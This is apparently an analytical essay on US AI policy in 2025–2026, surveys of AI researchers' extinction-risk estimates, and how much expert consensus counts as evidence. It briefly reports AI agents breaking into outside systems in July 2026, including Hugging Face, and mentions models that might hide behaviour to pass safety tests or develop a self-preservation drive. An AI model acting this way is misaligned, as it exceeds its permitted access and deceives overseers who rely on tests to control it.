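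Trump signed almost the same text on 2 June, twelve days after cancelling the ceremony. Under the final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order kept the clause against compulsory licences. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes one person's view that the order was a "fairly major win" for officials concerned about safety and a defeat for Sacks's side. That person thought the order was a mistake because it prepared the way for licensing.

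Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Mythos or Fable, a version of the same technology with more safeguards. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The company responded by shutting off both models for everyone. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), officials feared that attackers could get around the safeguards. By 1 July the department had lifted the controls, and Anthropic had promised to let the government test future models before release. DW reported that OpenAI was also asked to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

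This was the strongest action any US government had taken against an AI model, but it is unclear what it shows about officials' beliefs. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was unclear whether the motive was safety or dislike of Anthropic. No other agency formally reviewed the decision beforehand. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the law did not require such a review.

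Both sides of the May dispute could claim that events had proved them right. Sacks had passed on a warning about licensing, and within a month the government imposed a licence requirement, though under export law rather than the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without settled rules the government would improvise under pressure and overreach. At the time of the licence requirement, the order was in force, but officials had not yet worked out the procedure it called for.

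They finished that procedure in early August, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but did not publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release in September, and it was still secret when Conner (2026) examined the system in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October. The procedure does not cover open models, which anyone can download. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that it was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, the leading Chinese open models. Because the procedure is secret, outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the government thinks a model has to be before it should stay unreleased.

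### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and about two weeks after Amodei's call to slow down, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to build internal controls, monitor their own models, let independent auditors check them and have their boards oversee the work. They also promised to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. That last promise went beyond the June order because it concerned what AI might do without being asked, as in the July break-ins.

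The accord is voluntary and "morally binding" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*), and nobody can enforce it, though Trump said it was "almost like a constitution". Vance said on the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord contains no slowdown, and Trump used the occasion to repeat his support for building data centres quickly. He also told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which extends Nick Bostrom's term to ordinary systems such as chatbots that help people fill in government forms.

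The accord had no deadlines for two months, until a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some with them. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that each company must set up a safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, with no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. The companies will choose and pay their auditors, who therefore have a reason not to be too strict.

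In three years the government went from requiring companies to share safety test results, to requiring none, and then to relying on voluntary promises and an unpublished review system. Officials in 2026 speak about the danger much more seriously than they did in Paris, but their written rules are still weaker in one respect than Biden's, which required companies to report.

### Why the position changed

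A change of personnel explains the first turn almost completely. A new president took office and revoked the order the same day. Biden's officials had not changed their minds about AI, so the reversal did not involve an institution admitting a mistake. Personnel explains the second turn less well, because Trump, Vance, Bessent and Lutnick all held office both before and after Mythos. Sacks's departure removed the most prominent opponent of safety rules from the White House, but he stopped the May signing anyway. He may also have left because he was losing the argument, which would make his departure a result of the change.

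New capabilities fit the start of the second turn much better. Bessent and Powell met the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and officials were discussing government reviews within about a month. The accord's promise about unintended hacking followed the July break-ins. But new capabilities can draw officials' attention without determining their response. Models improved a great deal between October 2023 and February 2025, while the official position moved the other way. And no publicly known advance in AI occurred between 21 May, when Trump refused to sign an order, and 2 June, when he signed nearly the same one.

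The midterm elections of 3 November may explain some of the urgency in September, since polls gave politicians a reason to be seen doing something about AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans lacked trust in AI executives and only 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Trump's approval rating was also at a record low. The AI polls don't show that most voters feared extinction, because "serious harm to society" could mean lost jobs or fake videos.

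Some of the pressure came from Trump's own supporters. Days before the cancelled signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had asked him to make testing of advanced models compulsory. Kahn (2026) pointed out in the headline of *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of Trump's movement favoured regulation. This could help explain why Trump signed in June after all.

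Polls don't explain the government's shift in the spring well, though. Bessent and Powell met the bankers in private, so voters could not give them credit. The public had also distrusted AI for some time. When Sacks cited that distrust in November 2025, he blamed rich donors for it and proposed no safety measures. Trump kept supporting data centres in September although many communities opposed them and the issue threatened Republican candidates. The administration also set its deadlines for December, a month after the election, when it could have let the accord lapse quietly.

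Company interests best explain why the measures are so mild. AI executives and investors were among the largest donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife gave it $25 million. Industry objections helped stop the May order, and the final version cut the review period by two thirds. Companies that wanted to prevent binding laws also had good reason to sign a voluntary accord. Anthropic had another reason to cooperate, because it was preparing to sell shares and investors would dislike the risk that the government might switch off its products at any time.

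But the government cut off Anthropic's best models in June, which it would not have done if it simply did what AI companies wanted. The companies also disagree with one another, as the calls to Trump in May suggest, so following the industry's wishes could have led to several different policies. Donations may buy access to the president without determining which donors he listens to.

These explanations account for the change best in combination. The 2024 election brought in officials who distrusted the subject, and Mythos made one part of it impossible to ignore. Rivalry among advisers and companies determined the timing in May and June, and public anger probably added to the pressure in September. Officials need not have been hiding their fears in 2025, though some may have been. Sacks still treated the alarm as a political operation after Coxon resigned, which suggests he believed what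 he had been saying.

Chinese officials had access to much of the same evidence about AI but did not adopt the American change of tone in 2025. In January, the week Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. In July, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. In November, the month of Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex", Chen Deli, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, told a conference that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, mainly because it would take people's jobs.

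The contrast supports the view that American politics, more than anything learned about AI, drove the first turn. It is weaker evidence that Chinese leaders were more worried, because a country that is behind in a race gains from rules that restrain the country ahead, and Chinese companies kept releasing powerful open models. Chinese officials also have less freedom to contradict the party's line, so their steadier public statements reveal even less about their private views than American officials' statements do.

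## What AI researchers say when surveyed, 2016 to 2026

The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show what 1,171 employees were willing to say in public, but not how many of their colleagues agreed. An anonymous survey can help because respondents have less to fear, and organisers who invite a whole field can estimate how common each view is.

Surveys can mislead, especially if most people ignore the invitation. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. If 60 of those 200 reply, along with 90 of the other 800, the response rate is 15%, and worried researchers make up 40% of the replies, twice their true share.

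Wording can matter even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower numbers. This is called anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust it too little. AI researchers work with probabilities and may be less prone to it, but few have practice estimating the chance of extinction.

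### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, which asked nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first two surveys went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the third covered six conferences and journals. For the third, AI Impacts sent invitations to 18,459 working email addresses in October 2023 and offered $50 for taking part. About 15% of the recipients replied.

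| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that such machines turn out extremely bad for humanity | 5% | 5% | 5% |
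| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) described the wait as about eight years shorter, down from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time between the two surveys. The date then moved 13 years closer in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

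The second and third rows of the table ought to show similar dates. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Yet the 2023 respondents put the date for jobs 69 years after the date for tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls this surprising and offers no firm explanation. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that no disaster would interrupt science. Those asked about occupations first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them how much there was to automate.

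A smaller change in wording also made a large difference. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the event to become 50% likely, and the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 or 40 years. On the question about tasks, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34. A journalist could therefore have used the same survey to report that AI researchers expected machines to outperform people in 2040, 2057 or 2116.

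### Estimates of extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 of the respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. The field can therefore seem fairly relaxed or quite alarmed, depending on which figure a report quotes.

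Neither number describes a consensus. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. It also reports AI models' answers to the same question, the middle 90% of which ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers' range was more than five times as wide. Models that learned from much of the same text might be expected to agree, but the researchers had also read many of the same papers.

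AI Impacts asked another 661 people, chosen at random, a narrower question: how likely was it that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or the same loss of power? Their answers were higher than those to the broader question, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. They should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause such a disaster. The groups were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

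A third group of 655 estimated the chance of the same disaster within the next 100 years. Their median was also 5%, and their mean was 14.4%, slightly below the 16.2% for a question with no time limit. The exact percentages mean little when wording can double the median, but in all three versions, between 41% and 51% of the published AI researchers who responded put the chance at 10% or more.

Other surveys suggest less concern. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and the researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. The professors' answers are compatible with a median of 5%, since a person can expect a good outcome and still give an extremely bad one a 5% chance.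 In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

### Objections to the surveys

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints from AI researchers about the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, said many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that someone would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher believes. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey.

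Dietterich's objection could matter a great deal. Someone who sees a 10% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 30% chance of disaster if they do, should answer 30% when told to assume the machines will exist and about 3% otherwise. But the three questions about extinction did not include this assumption. If it had inflated the results, estimates should have been lower on those three questions than on the one that included it. They were higher, with 41% to 51% of respondents giving a chance of at least 10% when asked about extinction directly, compared with 38% when told to assume the machines will exist. Some people may have carried the assumption over from other parts of the survey, but the assumption does not seem to explain the high estimates.

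O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They object to treating AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and argue that asking for a probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk. AI Impacts partly agrees, since its paper warns readers not to treat the forecasts as a reliable guide to the truth. But finding out how many researchers take extinction seriously still requires asking them about it.

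AI Impacts described the survey vaguely in the invitation so that people could not decide to take part because of their views on extinction. It also tried to find out whether worried people were more likely to respond. Most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates, and people from the four newly added conferences and journals gave much the same answers as those from the original two. This makes a large bias less likely but can't rule one out, because nobody knows the opinions of the 85% who did not reply.

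### What researchers name as their main worry

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from 165,226 who had recently posted AI papers online. Their final sample contained 4,260 people in 92 countries, about 4.3% of those invited. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey.

One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box for the answer. The researchers read 3,718 replies and sorted them into categories, with up to three for each reply. No worry dominated:

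- Malicious use: 10.6%
- Misuse: 9.9%
- Misinformation: 8.8%
- Lost jobs: 7.1%
- Exaggerated claims about AI: 5.1%
- Existential risk: 3.4%

The small figure for existential risk depends partly on how the survey team sorted the replies. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) as separate categories. One reply under safety, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready", sounds much like a worry about catastrophe. All five categories add up to 12%, but the true share is probably lower because a single reply could fall into several of them. So between 3% and 12% of respondents named a worry of this kind, which is still a small minority.

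*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* reports these results, but its title overstates what the question can show. A researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of causing extinction might well write "misinformation" in the box and still be concerned about extinction.

The two surveys agree more than this title suggests. When AI Impacts asked people to rate eleven possible problems, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any problem. In the 2024 survey, 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, which is also compatible with the AI Impacts results. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues, who classed 41% of 2,352 AI scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits.

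People who specialise in AI risk give more alarming answers. The 2026 study of 272 specialists used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. The specialists came from industry, academia, government and community groups, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). They judged AI a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. MIT Sloan reports that their estimates of catastrophic risk were far above standard tolerability thresholds, the limits safety regulators use to decide how much danger is acceptable.

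The Delphi method lets people correct a mistake after seeing that others disagree, but it also lets them move towards the group's view merely because the group holds it. Its results are therefore weaker evidence of what each specialist would have said alone. They are also little evidence of what machine learning researchers in general think.

### How fast researchers want AI to advance

In a survey Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Earlier surveys found less support for a slowdown. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of O'Donovan's respondents in 2024 opposed developing AI as quickly as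 possible, while 29% were in favour.

These figures suggest that researchers have become more cautious, as one might expect after the break-ins and warnings of 2026, but the questions were too different to measure the change. Someone could oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" and still be happy with the current speed, or could want only the few largest companies to slow down. Repeating the 2023 question word for word would show much more reliably whether opinion has changed.

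Most researchers can favour slowing down AI even if only a few name extinction as their main worry. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 10 want a slowdown mainly because of extinction, 15 because of lost jobs, 15 because criminals might use AI and 15 because companies are releasing products they don't understand. Then 55 favour slowing down, although only 10 of the 100 would name extinction first. Ordinary Americans may be in a similar position. In an October 2026 poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and the concern shared by both parties' voters was jobs, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

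Fear of extinction and support for faster development can also both be more common in the same group. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of their respondents thought AGI was inevitable. These respondents were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The worried and the eager within that 51% may be different people. Someone who expects powerful AI may find it exciting or frightening, while someone who doesn't expect it has less reason to feel either way. Among those who disagreed that AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry.

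Field looked for the beliefs behind these preferences. Most of the 1,090 people he invited had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and members of a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. About 10% replied. The respondents' opinions tended to fall into two clusters. In one, AI is a controllable tool with no goals of its own, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves. In the other, AI is more like an agent, and a sufficiently advanced system will develop a drive to preserve itself.

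Respondents' confidence that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI was closely linked to how soon they wanted AGI. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted AGI soon rated their agreement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated theirs 1.8. This confidence may make people less cautious, or people who are eager for AGI may find it easier to believe that AI can be turned off.

The clusters are looser than their labels suggest. Field linked two opinions if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one opinion explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must therefore hold some beliefs from each cluster. The survey covered 111 people, some of whom Field knew personally, so it is more useful for suggesting why researchers disagree than for estimating how many are on each side.

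### What researchers think their colleagues believe

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey. NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The survey could also detect pluralistic ignorance, because respondents said whether they agreed with contested statements and then guessed what share of the field would agree.

The guesses were sometimes badly wrong. Researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues thought that making systems larger would solve most practical problems, and how many thought benchmarks were useful. They underestimated how many valued linguistics and work with other disciplines. A researcher who doubted that larger systems would be enough could have felt outnumbered even though most colleagues had the same doubts.

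According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 36% of respondents to the metasurvey agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey took place before ChatGPT, when many researchers still treated the subject as faintly embarrassing. But "plausible" is a low bar, and the statement covers catastrophes in which no machine escapes control, such as one caused by a faulty missile warning system. The 327 respondents were only about 5% of the people whose opinions the organisers wanted to measure.

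In 2023, AI Impacts asked some less precise questions about other people's opinions. It asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much". The forecasts were spread over many decades, so some respondents probably overestimated how many researchers agreed with them.

AI Impacts also asked 671 randomly chosen respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, a chance of at least 5%. Because the 671 were a random sample, the two percentages should apply to roughly the same population, so at least about 13% must have held both views.

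This could help explain why worried researchers stay quiet. A researcher who thinks that most worried people don't understand AI may not want to sound like one of them. The evidence is only suggestive, because the question was about "people" and many respondents probably thought of the general public instead of their colleagues. A better test would be to have researchers guess the median estimate of extinction risk in their own field.

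### How accurate the forecasts have been

By Benjamin Todd's scoring, AI researchers were among the many forecasters who had expected too little progress. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents thought it would take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years for it to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's count, AI had solved one such problem within three years. That proof would also be good enough for a top journal, so both forecasts were off by around two decades.

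Researchers have not always erred in this direction. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and the expected dates for 15 of them moved later, which suggests that the earlier respondents were too optimistic about many of them. The forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Between 2022 and 2023, the average date for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier, while the date for doing every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Respondents seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their forecasts for individual tasks.

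People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research if that research needs a fixed number of years. But more capable AI might also speed up safety research, and a system can become very good at mathematics without becoming harder to control. The researchers themselves did not treat AI's abilities and its dangers as closely connected. Their forecast for machines that could do every task moved 13 years closer in fourteen months, but over the same period their median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5% and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. Their mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes in general fell from 14% to 9%.

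No one can score the extinction estimates the way Todd scored the forecasts of progress. Suppose one researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction over the next century and another gives 50%, and both think the risk is constant from year to year. The first should put humanity's chance of surviving the next three years at 99.8%, and the second at 97.9%. Surviving those three years would therefore be almost no evidence about which of them is right.

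Some forecasts that can eventually be checked are more closely related to control. In 2023, 82% of respondents thought it likely that by 2043 some of the most advanced AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. OpenAI's agents arguably did this when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The median respondent gave less than an even chance that such systems would try to gain power, the only one of eleven traits rated that low. 61% thought it unlikely that users of a typical advanced system in 2028 could learn the true reasons for its choices.

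## When agreement among experts is evidence

Most readers can't check for themselves whether the AI researchers who fear extinction are right, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who give the estimates. Counting how many experts agree can mislead them badly, because even a thousand people may all hold an opinion for the same reason.

### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, other experts' assessments of their competence (including their degrees), their interests and biases, and their track records.

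Laypeople struggle to use experts' arguments to decide which expert to believe, since they can't check most of the premises. But someone watching a debate may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thought this was some evidence that the first expert knows more, though he warned that quick, smooth answers may only show that a speaker has practised.

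An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Outsiders have more trouble spotting a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for grants may exaggerate their field's results, and the other experts a layperson might consult usually work in the same field.

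Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson in 2000 could not work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone whose predictions keep coming true probably knows the subject. Some forecasts of what AI will be able to do can already be checked this way, but estimates of the chance of extinction can't be.

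### When another believer adds nothing

Goldman's example of a misleading majority is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Goldman used probability theory to show why the followers' agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief.

Suppose an expert accepts true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. She is four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true, so a reader who thought the claim 50% likely should move to 80% on learning that she accepts it. Then a second expert agrees with her. If he always copies her, he would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, and the reader should stay at 80%. The same is true if he copies her only 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to copy her when she is right and when she is wrong.

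But suppose he checks her reasons, and agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. His agreement is then three times as likely if the claim is true. Together the two experts make the odds 12 to 1, so the reader should be about 92% confident in the claim. His agreement can therefore add evidence even if he learned from her, as long as he would have caught some of her mistakes. In an informational cascade, everyone from the third person on copies the earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, so their agreement adds none.

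The philosopher David Coady argued in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail if followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If a scientist has worked with two rivals for years and defers to one of them, that choice gives outsiders useful information about both. The philosopher Zach Barnett proposed a different test: whether anyone could have predicted the agreement. If it was certain in advance that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one of their opinions.

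### How many opinions a consensus contains

Most experts are neither clones nor strangers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information such partly dependent sources provide. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, each makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

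σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of k fully independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

| Experts | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If experts' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, 1,000 experts provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is ten. This is because averaging cancels the mistakes experts make separately but not the ones they share. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) called it surprising how little an additional correlated expert usually contributes.

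The formula is exact only if all the experts are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated, and the errors average zero over many questions. Clemen and Winkler mostly studied errors that follow a bell curve. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction fit these conditions poorly, because a minority are very high. If the whole field is also biased in one direction, the effective number of experts makes its average look more reliable than it is.

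The right value of ρ is also hard to find. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list studies in which experts' forecasts had correlations between 0.60 and 0.97. The lowest figure comes from 13 managers and sales staff at *Time*, who used the same five facts to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. But these are correlations between forecasts, and good forecasts are similar partly because they are all close to the truth. The formula uses the correlation between errors, which nobody can calculate before the outcome, so a ρ of 0.1 for extinction is only an illustration.

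Experts may also form separate camps. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that if the camps are independent of each other, the best method is to average within each camp and then take a weighted average of the results. For example, if a camp of 900 and a camp of 100 each have an internal correlation of 0.1 and no correlation with each other, the large camp is worth 9.9 independent opinions and the small one 9.2, so the two deserve nearly equal weight. This matters for AI because machine learning researchers far outnumber safety researchers. However, the two groups are not fully independent, since they read many of the same papers, and one may be better informed than the other.

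### The same consensus in two fields

A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real, then learns that nearly all the experts say it is. If the danger is real, the experts had an 80% chance of reaching this consensus. How much the reader should change that 20% estimate depends on how likely the experts were to reach the same consensus if the danger is not real.

In one field, rival laboratories test each other's claims and a researcher can become famous by showing that a danger is imaginary. The chance of a false consensus there is 5%. By Bayes's theorem, the reader's new estimate should be

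(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 80%.

In another field, people who doubt the danger rarely join, those who start to doubt it lose their grants, and nobody can test the claim. Experts there would have a 70% chance of agreeing that the danger is real even if it weren't, so the same calculation gives a 22% probability that it is real. The experts agree to the same extent in both fields, but the reader learns almost nothing from the agreement in the second. The same calculation applies to a consensus that a danger is imaginary.

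Nobody knows the true figures for AI, so readers may be tempted to choose ones that justify ignoring a consensus they dislike. One safeguard is to estimate the strength of the social pressure before learning what the experts think. Very strong pressure can make a consensus uninformative, but agreement is evidence against a claim only if experts are more likely to agree on it when it is false.

### Miller's three conditions

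In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argued that Goldman's test was too simple. Scientists who divide the work and criticise one another's drafts depend on each other heavily, but their joint conclusion deserves more trust than that of someone working alone. Even people who have never met can make the same mistake as one another.

Miller's example is stomach ulcers. He thinks several unrelated things kept doctors from accepting that bacteria caused them: a prominent scientist's 1954 paper had supposedly refuted the idea, the stomach seemed too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from pills that patients took for years than from a single course of antibiotics. Not everyone agrees that doctors were slow, but the example shows how different motives can lead to one conclusion.

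Miller proposed that people may infer knowledge from a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He thought this likely under three conditions, which a group can meet to varying degrees.

For agreement to count as evidence, the experts should share standards of evidence and mean roughly the same thing by their words. Miller contrasts this with the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where countries endorsed terms such as "reproductive rights" but interpreted them differently. The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI has a similar weakness.

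Several kinds of evidence should also support the same conclusion, the experts should not be ignoring contrary evidence, and the people who agree should be socially diverse. Miller asks readers to imagine a consensus that secondhand smoke does not cause lung cancer. Studies of patients find no link, and chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. It then turns out that tobacco companies helped fund every study. The different kinds of evidence still agree, but the funding now explains the consensus better than the truth of the conclusion does. Agreement that included scientists without tobacco funding would be more convincing.

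### What AI experts have in common

People on each side of the AI dispute share influences that could lead them to make the same errors:

- Training: Many safety researchers have read the same books and forums. Machine learning researchers learn a common set of methods, and many know little of the safety literature.
- Employers: Anthropic's chief executive has endorsed the warnings, while Meta's leaders stayed out of the 2023 statement.
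- Funders: A few donors connected to effective altruism pay for much of the work on extinction risk. The NeurIPS conference, where mainstream researchers publish, depends heavily on money from the AI industry.
- Friends: Some researchers have friends who often discuss the danger, and others have colleagues who find the subject rude.
- Equity: Employees with shares have a reason to play down dangers that could bring regulation, but also a reason to make their product sound powerful.
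- Political allegiance: Trump's supporters had a reason to distrust talk of safety in 2025, and people who already wanted to restrain large technology companies had a reason to welcome it.

This helps a reader decide which opinions should carry the most weight, though it doesn't give a number for ρ or show that either side is wrong. By Barnett's test, one more worried employee at Anthropic adds little evidence, because anyone could have predicted the worry. A Meta executive who concluded that the danger was grave would add more, and so would a safety researcher who concluded that it was exaggerated and gave up a grant to say so. Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind counted for a lot partly because his training and employer gave him reason to stay calm.

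### Which claims have independent evidence

The claim that very capable AI is near does best on Miller's test of varied evidence. Benchmark scores, solved mathematical problems and the results of old forecasts all support it, and this evidence comes from people with different interests.

There is some varied evidence that AI could escape human control, including theoretical arguments, laboratory tests and the break-ins of July 2026, which were not planned demonstrations. But a small community produced many of the arguments and tests, and outsiders seldom check them. Even allowing for the small size of Navaie's sample, probably no more than about 28% of alignment papers cite independent verification. The break-ins also involved today's models, which people were able to stop.

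The opposite claim, that people can keep control, is harder to support. Navaie points out that safety researchers have to show that something will not happen even when someone tries to make it happen. A model may also pass a safety test by hiding its behaviour.

The size of the risk has much less independent evidence behind it. Estimates of the chance of extinction are mostly judgements about the same few arguments, so a survey of 2,000 researchers may contain only a handful of independent opinions. Whether to slow AI development depends partly on what China would do and on how people weigh present benefits against future dangers. Machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of either, so their agreement on a slowdown would mainly show what they want.

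### What a consensus body could add

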